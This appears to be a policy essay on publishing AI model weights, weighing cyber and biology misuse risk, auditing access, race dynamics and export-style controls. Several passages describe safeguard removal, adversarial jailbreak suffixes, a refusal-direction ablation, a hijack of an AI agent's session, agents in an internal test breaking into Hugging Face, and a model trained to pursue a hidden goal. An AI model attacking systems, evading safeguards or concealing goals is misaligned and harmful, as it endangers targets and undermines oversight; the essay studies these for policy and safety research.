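Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a paper's ideas, its code and a model's weights each help different people. Compare a paper describing a training method, such as DeepSeek's way of scoring groups of answers, with the weights of a model that is good at breaking into networks. Suppose a share *a* of some group could use the published item, and a share *d* would have had something equivalent anyway. Anyone who can discover a thing can presumably use it, so publication helps

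*a* − *d*

of the group. The percentages below are invented to show how the answer changes.

| Possible attackers | Paper: *a*, *d* | Helped by the paper | Weights: *a*, *d* | Helped by the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State hacking agencies | 90%, 80% | 10% | 100%, 70% | 30% |
| Criminal gangs with a few good programmers | 5%, 1% | 4% | 80%, 5% | 75% |
| People with no training | 0%, 0% | 0% | 10%, 0% | 10% |

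A paper describing an AI method mainly helps organisations that already have chips and specialists. A criminal gang that reads it still has no model, and hospitals and banks can't do much with it either, so publication has little immediate effect on attackers or defenders. The main reasons to withhold the paper concern competition between companies or countries. In the longer run, a good method also helps developers build more dangerous models, but that effect is hard to trace to a single paper, particularly when several laboratories are working on the same idea.

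Publishing a model's weights gives a gang the result of a training run it could never have paid for, and the gang can remove the safeguards. A hospital's IT staff could not have trained the model either, but they could use it to find holes in their own network. The weights therefore help both sides a great deal, and the outcome depends on whether defenders can find and fix the holes before attackers use them.

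A developer could reasonably publish the method but withhold the weights until the owners of important systems have had time to use the model. Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted releases resemble the first stage of this plan, but neither company has promised to publish the weights later.

### Marginal risk in 2024

Much of the later debate about open weights has used the term "marginal risk", the harm a release adds beyond what is already possible without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed assessing it in six steps:

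1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They also applied their risk assessment steps to two threats. Open image models had made it much easier to create fake sexual pictures of particular people and had already hurt victims, so the marginal risk was considerable. The marginal risk from using open models to find software flaws was low, because attackers already had good automatic tools and the researchers knew of no evidence that any attacker had successfully used open models to find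 flaws.

The US telecommunications agency, the NTIA, took a similar approach in a report to the president that July. NTIA's *Background* chapter counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater with public weights than with private ones, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time" but to monitor them and keep the option of restricting some later.

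The last condition can hide a large risk. If each new open model is 5% more capable than the one before, no single release looks important, but ten of them increase capability by 63%. NTIA warned that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to distribute another. It also admitted that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after the dangerous model was public.

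The low rating for cyber risk depended on assumptions that have become less plausible. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures their cyber skill by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

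In December 2026 AISI announced that two closed OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over the protected research section of Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no attack route planted in it. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human team defended the network, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The test doesn't show that they could defeat a well-defended company, but it's hard to reconcile with an assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders won't change much as models improve.

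The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry. These attacks count towards the marginal risk of open weights only if the attackers used an open model and could not have carried them out with a closed model or older tools.

### How far open models trail at hacking

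NTIA advised the government to measure how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, according to the summary in the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. In July 2026, AISI published such a measurement for cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

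To test specific skills such as finding flaws and breaking codes, AISI gave each model 70 tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years' experience. AISI also ran simulated attacks on a corporate network with about 20 machines. Each attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
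|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Network attack | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |

AISI's headline lag of 4 to 7 months is for the best open model. In its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

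The lag became shorter, but the difference in ability may not have shrunk. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every *T* months, a lag of *L* months means the leader can complete tasks

2^(*L*/*T*)

times as long. For 2025, taking the middle of AISI's range for *L* and its estimate of eight months for *T*, the answer is 2^(8/8), or 2. With a lag of 5.5 months and a doubling time of 4.7, it is about 2.3. So the newest closed models were still roughly as far ahead as before.

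AISI tried no special techniques to get the most out of the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. It trusts its results from the network attacks less than those from the 70 tasks because it had fewer attacks than tasks, and its networks had no active defenders. It also declined to predict whether open developers would match the jump in ability that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April.

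A later test suggests that open models still trailed the leading American models when Moonshot released Kimi K3. AISI and its American counterpart tested K3 on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws from the Chrome browser to measure how far a model gets towards a working attack. K3 averaged 32.2%, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It also completed a full network attack once in ten attempts. K3 was still the strongest open model yet, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with any of these attacks.

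### OpenAI's worst-case test

A model's test scores at release are a poor guide to what people can do with it after removing its safeguards. OpenAI tried to account for this before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company made private versions that no longer refused requests and trained them to be as good as possible at biology or hacking. The researchers assumed an attacker with real expertise and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

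They compared these versions with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open models: DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The biology version did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, where it was one point ahead. It generally beat the other open models, but often only slightly. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1. The hacking version scored below o3 on every test, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

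According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that even these versions did not reach "High", the company's threshold for capabilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm. That conclusion contributed to the decision to publish.

The comparison probably overstated the danger of gpt-oss relative to the other open models, because they got no extra training, which could have raised their scores. But it may have understated what a determined attacker could do with gpt-oss, because OpenAI's training sets were small and its software tools basic. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although it published the results and used outside tests.

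The finding applies to one model in mid-2025. About a year later, GLM-5.2 could perform roughly as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the first 11 steps of AISI's 32-step attack. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could move open models past a dangerous threshold even if no single release was a clear improvement on the last. They therefore recommended judging absolute risk as well as marginal risk. By that standard, a developer would have to withhold a model above some level of danger, even if a rival had already published one almost as good.

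### A laboratory trial with novices

Biology tests on a computer may exaggerate how much a model helps someone at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this question. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The participants worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks stood in for the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

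Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the main set of three tasks. So few people succeeded that we can learn almost nothing from the difference. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but chance could plausibly explain that too. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The true figure could be anywhere from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

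The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of that summer on beginners working alone, but weak evidence against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. They warn against treating the result as a worst case, since models and their users have both improved.

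AISI had reported more alarming results two months earlier. In its tests, non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also reports that models had overtaken experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work. These results can be consistent with the trial if AI helps people more with planning and advice than with the manual skill needed to carry out a plan.

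The trial used only closed AI models, so it did not directly measure the marginal risk of open weights. Open models such as Kimi K2.6 have since caught up with the trial's models on general ability, even with GPT-5. GPT-5 was probably the strongest model in the trial, though participants could use it only from about the seventh week. If the same trial were repeated with today's closed models and found a large effect, that would be an early warning about the following year's open models.

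### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Developers might be able to publish weights more safely if the model had never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on unfiltered text and some on filtered text. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might bear on biological weapons. In one version, a small model then checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining text. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

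The filtered models scored much lower on harmless questions about related biology, which were used to measure knowledge of the topic, and did as well as the others on general tests. When the researchers deliberately trained the models on the missing material, the filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, over ten times as much training as earlier safeguards could withstand.

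The protection has a serious gap, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues also tested only small models, with multiple-choice questions. A larger model might work out some of what the filter had removed, and nobody has shown publicly that the method works on frontier models.

Filtering may also have to be thorough. OpenAI cut certain biology-related sources in gpt-oss's training text by about half, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model knew about as much biology as they would have expected without the cut.

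Filtering training data seems less promising for hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small number of documents, but hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming, which no developer wants to remove. When gpt-oss failed at hacking tasks, it was usually because it used its time and tools poorly or stopped too early. Developers are trying to fix those faults in every model, for reasons unrelated to hacking.

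### What defenders gain from open weights

Small organisations have the most to gain from open models. A town council or the volunteers who maintain a free program may not get into a restricted-access scheme, and may not be able to afford it if they do. NTIA (2024) gave wider access for small companies, researchers, non-profits and individuals as a main reason for supporting open weights. In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models could reliably solve, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost an average of $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. At DeepSeek's price a small team could check its code every week, but attackers pay the same price.

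Defenders can also run an open model on their own machines. A bank can search its network for weaknesses without sending a list of them to another company, and nobody else can withdraw the model during an emergency or change how it behaves. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that restricting open models would take away tools like these and reduce competition, and that the lost innovation is a greater danger than the security risk.

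More people looking for flaws should also mean faster repairs. Kapoor and colleagues cite work in which language models improved a popular tool for finding bugs in open-source software. Defenders have an advantage because they can see their own code and records of activity, while an outsider has to guess. But they have to worry about every flaw, and an attacker needs only one.

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed systems. Its value depends on how fast people install fixes. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw, the software's maker issues a patch at once, and half of the systems still exposed install it every *h* months. When an open model able to find the same flaw arrives after *L* months, the share still exposed is

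2^(−*L*/*h*)

With a lag of four months, about 6% of systems are still exposed if *h* is one month, and half are still exposed if *h* is four months. Extending the lag to seven months would reduce the exposed share in the second case to 30%. Phones and web browsers update themselves quickly, but factories and hospitals often run old equipment for years. For them, spending money to replace or isolate old machines may do more good than delaying the publication of weights by a few months.

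The argument that publication helps defenders is strongest for models that add little to what attackers can already download. It is weaker for a model much more capable than any existing open one, because attackers might be the first to use its weights, and many of the small organisations it could help have no staff who would know how to use it.

### Evidence that could decide the matter

Someone could repeat the novice trial with current models and a third group using only open-weight ones. It would have to be much bigger. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with AI, a standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

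*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, each group needs about 320 people, or roughly 950 in all. Easier tasks would need fewer people but would be less like the real threat.

For hacking, experimenters could add a defending team to simulations like AISI's. They could give the attackers and the defenders an open model, a closed one or none, in every combination, and measure how often attacks succeed and how long repairs take. If open models helped the defenders at least as much as the attackers, the case for publishing would be much stronger. The defenders should include overworked generalists like those who look after a small hospital's computers, since testing only experts at a security company would overstate how much open models help defence.

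Developers could also run the kind of tests OpenAI ran on gpt-oss before every release and have an independent laboratory check the results. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with existing tools and closed models. It adds that a comparison at release can't settle how much harm will follow, because people keep modifying a model after they download it.

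Real attacks would provide the most direct evidence. Investigators could record which model an attacker used, whether its weights were public, and whether older tools would have been enough. They would also need the same details about attacks that failed because a defender had used an open model to find the vulnerability first, but targets have even less reason to report those.

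## Whether openness makes AI development safer

Besides deliberate misuse, AI could do harm if a developer overlooks a dangerous fault in its own model, or if a company or government that gets far ahead of everyone else abuses its position. Supporters of openness think it reduces both risks, because outsiders catch what the developer missed and groups with similar capabilities keep one another in check. In 2015, OpenAI's founders argued for spreading AI widely, but within a month they were privately discussing when to become less open.

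### How OpenAI changed its position

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to ask whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". He wanted the technology to belong to the world through a non-profit. In June he wrote that AI should empower individuals, because a "distributed version of the future" seemed the safest. Both emails appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects messages released through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts.

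When it launched in December, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. It wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". A day later, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same sentence from OpenAI's website with the ending "as is possible safely". The version now on the site omits "safely".

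The founders had never planned to publish everything. In November Altman had proposed bylaws requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity. On 2 January 2016, Musk forwarded an email from a critic who thought open-sourcing AI could make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that AI might improve very suddenly and that a safe system might be harder to build than an unsafe one. In that case, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware. He concluded that it would "make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk agreed.

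Greg Brockman, another founder, prepared a more hopeful answer for *Wired* that March. If many AI agents had about the same capabilities, he wrote, "they could keep any one bad actor in check". But he too expected that OpenAI might not immediately share a dangerous technology. On an early mission page, OpenAI promised not to keep information private for private benefit, but said it expected to create formal processes for withholding technology over safety concerns.

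OpenAI published Sutskever's email only in March 2024, in a blog post defending itself against Musk's lawsuit. In the same post, OpenAI (2024) wrote that its leaders had realised in early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars a year, far more than they could raise as a non-profit. A company that needs that much from investors has a commercial reason to keep its best work private. OpenAI therefore had both safety and commercial reasons for secrecy, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each influenced its decisions.

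OpenAI's leaders have since admitted to mistakes in opposite directions. Sutskever told The Verge in 2023 that the company had been wrong to share so much, because AGI would be too powerful to give away. In January 2025, 11 days after DeepSeek released R1, Altman wrote on Reddit that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source and needed a different strategy, though he said not everyone at the company agreed and it was not the top priority. Given the timing, competition explains his remark at least as well as any new evidence about safety. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss that August but kept its stronger models closed.

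### Faults that outsiders found

Some safety research is possible only with a model's weights, and research on open models can expose weaknesses in closed ones. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) looked for strings of characters that make a chatbot answer requests it should refuse. They used the weights of small open models to calculate which changes to a string would work best. The finished strings often worked on the closed model GPT-3.5 too, less often on GPT-4 and hardly ever on Claude 2.

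*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that, in each of 13 open chat models, refusals depended largely on one pattern in the model's internal activity. Removing that pattern stopped the model from refusing and did little damage to its other abilities. People who design safeguards need to know this, but the finding also counts against publishing the weights of a dangerous model, because it shows how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

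Open weights also let outsiders check a developer they have no reason to trust. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19% of ordinary tests. The rate rose to about 27% when CrowdStrike told the model the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so filters in DeepSeek's online service could not have caused the difference.

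Outsiders have also found serious faults in closed products. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI first thought that an attacker could not use the flaws, but when it combined them with a trick that misled the AI model, it could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI had given CAISI early access to the product, which helped the team understand the design.

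METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI systems could act dangerously on their own, has had more access than that. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. In March it reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developer's work. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public version to match a revised text that METR had received. In May METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's case about the risks of automated AI research. For example, METR thought a survey on the use of the model provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

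A researcher who had only Claude's weights could not have checked either report, because Anthropic's arguments depended on evidence from inside the company. Studying a published model also could not have shown outsiders what happened in OpenAI's worst known incident, when agents running in an internal test broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Investigators needed the agents' records to find that about 700 of some 1,200 had joined the attack.

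But the investigation also shows the limits of a small team. Three researchers from METR and another non-profit spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Publishing the records would have let many more people read them, though it might also have given attackers some useful methods.

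### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei proposed a way for outsiders to examine a closed developer without making it publish everything. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. As a first step, Anthropic would give independent evaluators employee-level access to check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, read this as an admission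 that a long report isn't necessarily complete.

Six METR employees were working inside Anthropic by 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto their findings, and METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* says METR keeps the six separate even from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

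OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | One run; the scope of a second assessment is still under discussion |
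| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

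In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes these projects but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which staff they may meet. This access is well short of what Altman promised. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says it gives each team the code, data and internal models it needs, and describes the agreements as a first phase.

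Employees also have to feel free to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, other staff may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

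Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies create another difficulty. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although its *Featured Research* notes that companies have provided access to their models and free use of them. Accenture, a consulting firm, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic when Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators wrote an open letter against such commercial ties. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners inside big banks, whom regulators choose and the banks can't dismiss, but it admits that the comparison is imperfect.

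*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) suggests that an auditor's success depends heavily on the kind of access they have. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what it was. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Most open-weight releases give outsiders the weights without the data, whereas an embedded evaluator can have both.

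The public's advantage is in numbers. If each of *n* people working independently has a chance *p* of finding a fault, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

In a hypothetical example, six insiders who each have a 20% chance of finding a fault would together find it 74% of the time, while a hundred outsiders who each have a 2% chance would find it 87% of the time. Both totals are too high because real reviewers share ideas and blind spots. But if the only sign of the fault is in training records that outsiders can't see, they have no chance of finding it, however many of them look.

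Embedded evaluators could therefore provide most of the safety benefit for faults that arise in training or internal use, if they can get and keep terms like METR's at Anthropic. They are a poorer substitute for open models when nobody knows yet what to look for. Zou and Arditi could start their projects without convincing a developer that the question was worth studying. Open models a few months behind the frontier already allow a lot of this exploratory research, so it doesn't require publishing the most capable ones.

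### Racing to the precipice

Publication can also make developers less careful by helping their competitors catch up. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2016, analysed this with a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the model describes them like this:

- Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*.
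- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The enmity *e* runs from 0, if the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

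Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − *Δ*, so that is what winning is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the follower values that at 1 − *e*. The follower has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

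*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *Δ*

which simplifies to *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without provoking the follower, so it chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, or 1 if *Δ*/*e* is greater than 1.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4. The follower would get 0.2 from winning and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from staying out, so it gains nothing by cutting corners. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. A lead of 0.5 or more would let the leader be completely safe.

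Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information could add to the danger. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Total ignorance may sound absurd, but they thought it was close to the state of AI research at the time, because teams knew what resources they had and not how hard the problem was. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1:

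| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. In this example, five teams are more dangerous than two whatever they know. However, if capabilities vary widely and each team knows only its own, extra teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. When teams already know their own capabilities, learning about their rivals' can raise or lower the risk. It lowers the risk in the table, but raises it from 33% to 42% with two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2.

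Publishing test scores therefore has no single effect in the model. Publishing methods probably shortens the lead, since followers can copy what the leader has learned. But Armstrong and colleagues mention sharing technologies and discoveries as a way to reduce enmity. If publication halved the lead to 0.1 and enmity to 0.25, safety would stay at 0.4. Publishing safety techniques could also help by making each precaution slow a team down less, an effect the model leaves out.

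These percentages are not forecasts, because the model simplifies how AI is developed. It has a single race with a single winner, whereas real developers release one AI system after another and can learn from small accidents. Every precaution reduces capability by the same amount, although customers often want a more reliable product. The teams know exactly how much risk they are taking, are equally hostile to one another, can't make agreements, and face no regulators or auditors. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the model could be refined, for example by letting enmity differ between teams or making capabilities uncertain.

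Amodei thinks competition can make companies safer. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's example from recruitment. Anthropic asks people who accept its job offers to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz likes this tactic but objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set the example, which encourages others to race too. Amodei now wants the whole industry to slow down, so he evidently doesn't think a good example is enough.

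### The danger of a single winner

The race model treats any AI that works as a success for the team that built it, whatever that team does with it. OpenAI's founders worried about what the winning team would do, first at DeepMind and later in their own organisation. In February 2016 Musk wrote that a victory for DeepMind would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". According to OpenAI's 2024 account, by late 2017 Musk wanted majority ownership of the company, initial control of its board and the post of chief executive. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that Brockman and Sutskever then objected to any arrangement that would let him make himself a dictator.

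Bostrom set out the conflict in 2017, when he argued that openness makes a monopoly less likely but may tighten the race. Which effect matters more depends on how large each danger is. Let *a* be the chance that AI causes a disaster by accident, and *m* the chance that someone abuses the power of a working system to dominate everyone else. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the chance of avoiding both is

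(1 − *a*)(1 − *m*)

Suppose publication raises *a* but lowers *m*. If *a* rises from 60% to 80%, as in the worked example, publication can be worth it only if *m* started above 50%. If *a* rises from 2% to 4% and *m* started at 10%, publication is worth it as long as it brings *m* below about 8%. So people who expect accidents to be rare can reasonably accept a closer race to avoid a monopoly, while people who think powerful AI is very hard to control can't. Much of the disagreement about openness comes from disagreement about how likely accidents are.

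The calculation also assumes that publication reduces *m*. Brockman's argument requires agents with about the same capabilities, but published methods don't give everyone the same number of chips. Open-weight models that trail by a few months can keep customers, researchers and smaller countries from depending on one supplier, which is much of what Konwinski wants. They would do little to protect against a company or state that used a short lead to gain a lasting advantage.

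Several closed developers watching one another could also prevent a monopoly, though they would still be a small group. Embedded evaluators help less with this problem than with faults in a model. They can warn the public that a company is misusing its position, but they can't take away any of its power, and a company that had already escaped outside control could ignore them.

### Ways to find out

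Researchers could extend the hidden-goal experiment by planting a range of faults in several models and giving teams different kinds of access, such as ordinary use, the weights, or the weights plus training records and staff interviews. A large group of unpaid volunteers with only the weights should take part alongside small professional teams. Some faults should be of kinds nobody has described before, because volunteers are most likely to outperform professionals on those. If the professionals found nearly all the faults that the volunteers did, publication would add little to a good audit.

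Companies hold the evidence needed to test the race model, which predicts that developers take fewer precautions when they think their lead is small. For each AI release, evaluators could record how far ahead of its nearest rival the developer thought it was, how long it spent on safety tests, and which planned tests it cut short or skipped. Developers would have to write down their estimated lead before testing began, so that nobody could change it later to explain a rushed release. If twenty or thirty releases showed no link between smaller leads and fewer precautions, there would be much less reason to withhold research to protect a leader's margin for safety.

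Concentration of power is harder to study before it happens, but dependence on one supplier can be studied in advance. A government could tell a few hospitals and public agencies to work for a month as though their main AI company had cut them off, and measure how well they managed with open-weight models. The results would show which organisations could refuse a supplier's demands.

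## Whether governments can restrict publication in practice

The United States has tried to control nuclear weapons data, university science and cryptography, with mixed results. Officials have recently applied some of the same legal tools to AI.

### Bombs, laboratories and ciphers

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set the strictest rule. It made nearly all information about designing nuclear weapons and producing their fuel "restricted data", which is secret from the moment it exists unless officials release it. The government interprets this to include such information even when a private citizen works it out alone.

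In 1979 the US government invoked the secrecy rule in the Atomic Energy Act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked the article, but that September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from another amateur containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. No appeals court decided whether the rule was constitutional. The publication seems to have done little harm, since readers still lacked the material to build a bomb.

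In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel under the physicist Dale Corson studied how American technology was reaching the Soviet Union. It found that a great deal was leaking, but that open science accounted for very little of it. The panel preferred to stay ahead by achievement, and it recommended restricting unclassified university research only if the work met four conditions:

- The technology is developing quickly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
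- It has direct military uses, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
- Getting it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries that guard it equally well.

A model as good at hacking as Mythos arguably meets all of the Corson test's conditions at its release. It stops meeting the condition about sources once a Chinese developer catches up, so the test would justify delaying publication for months but not permanent secrecy.

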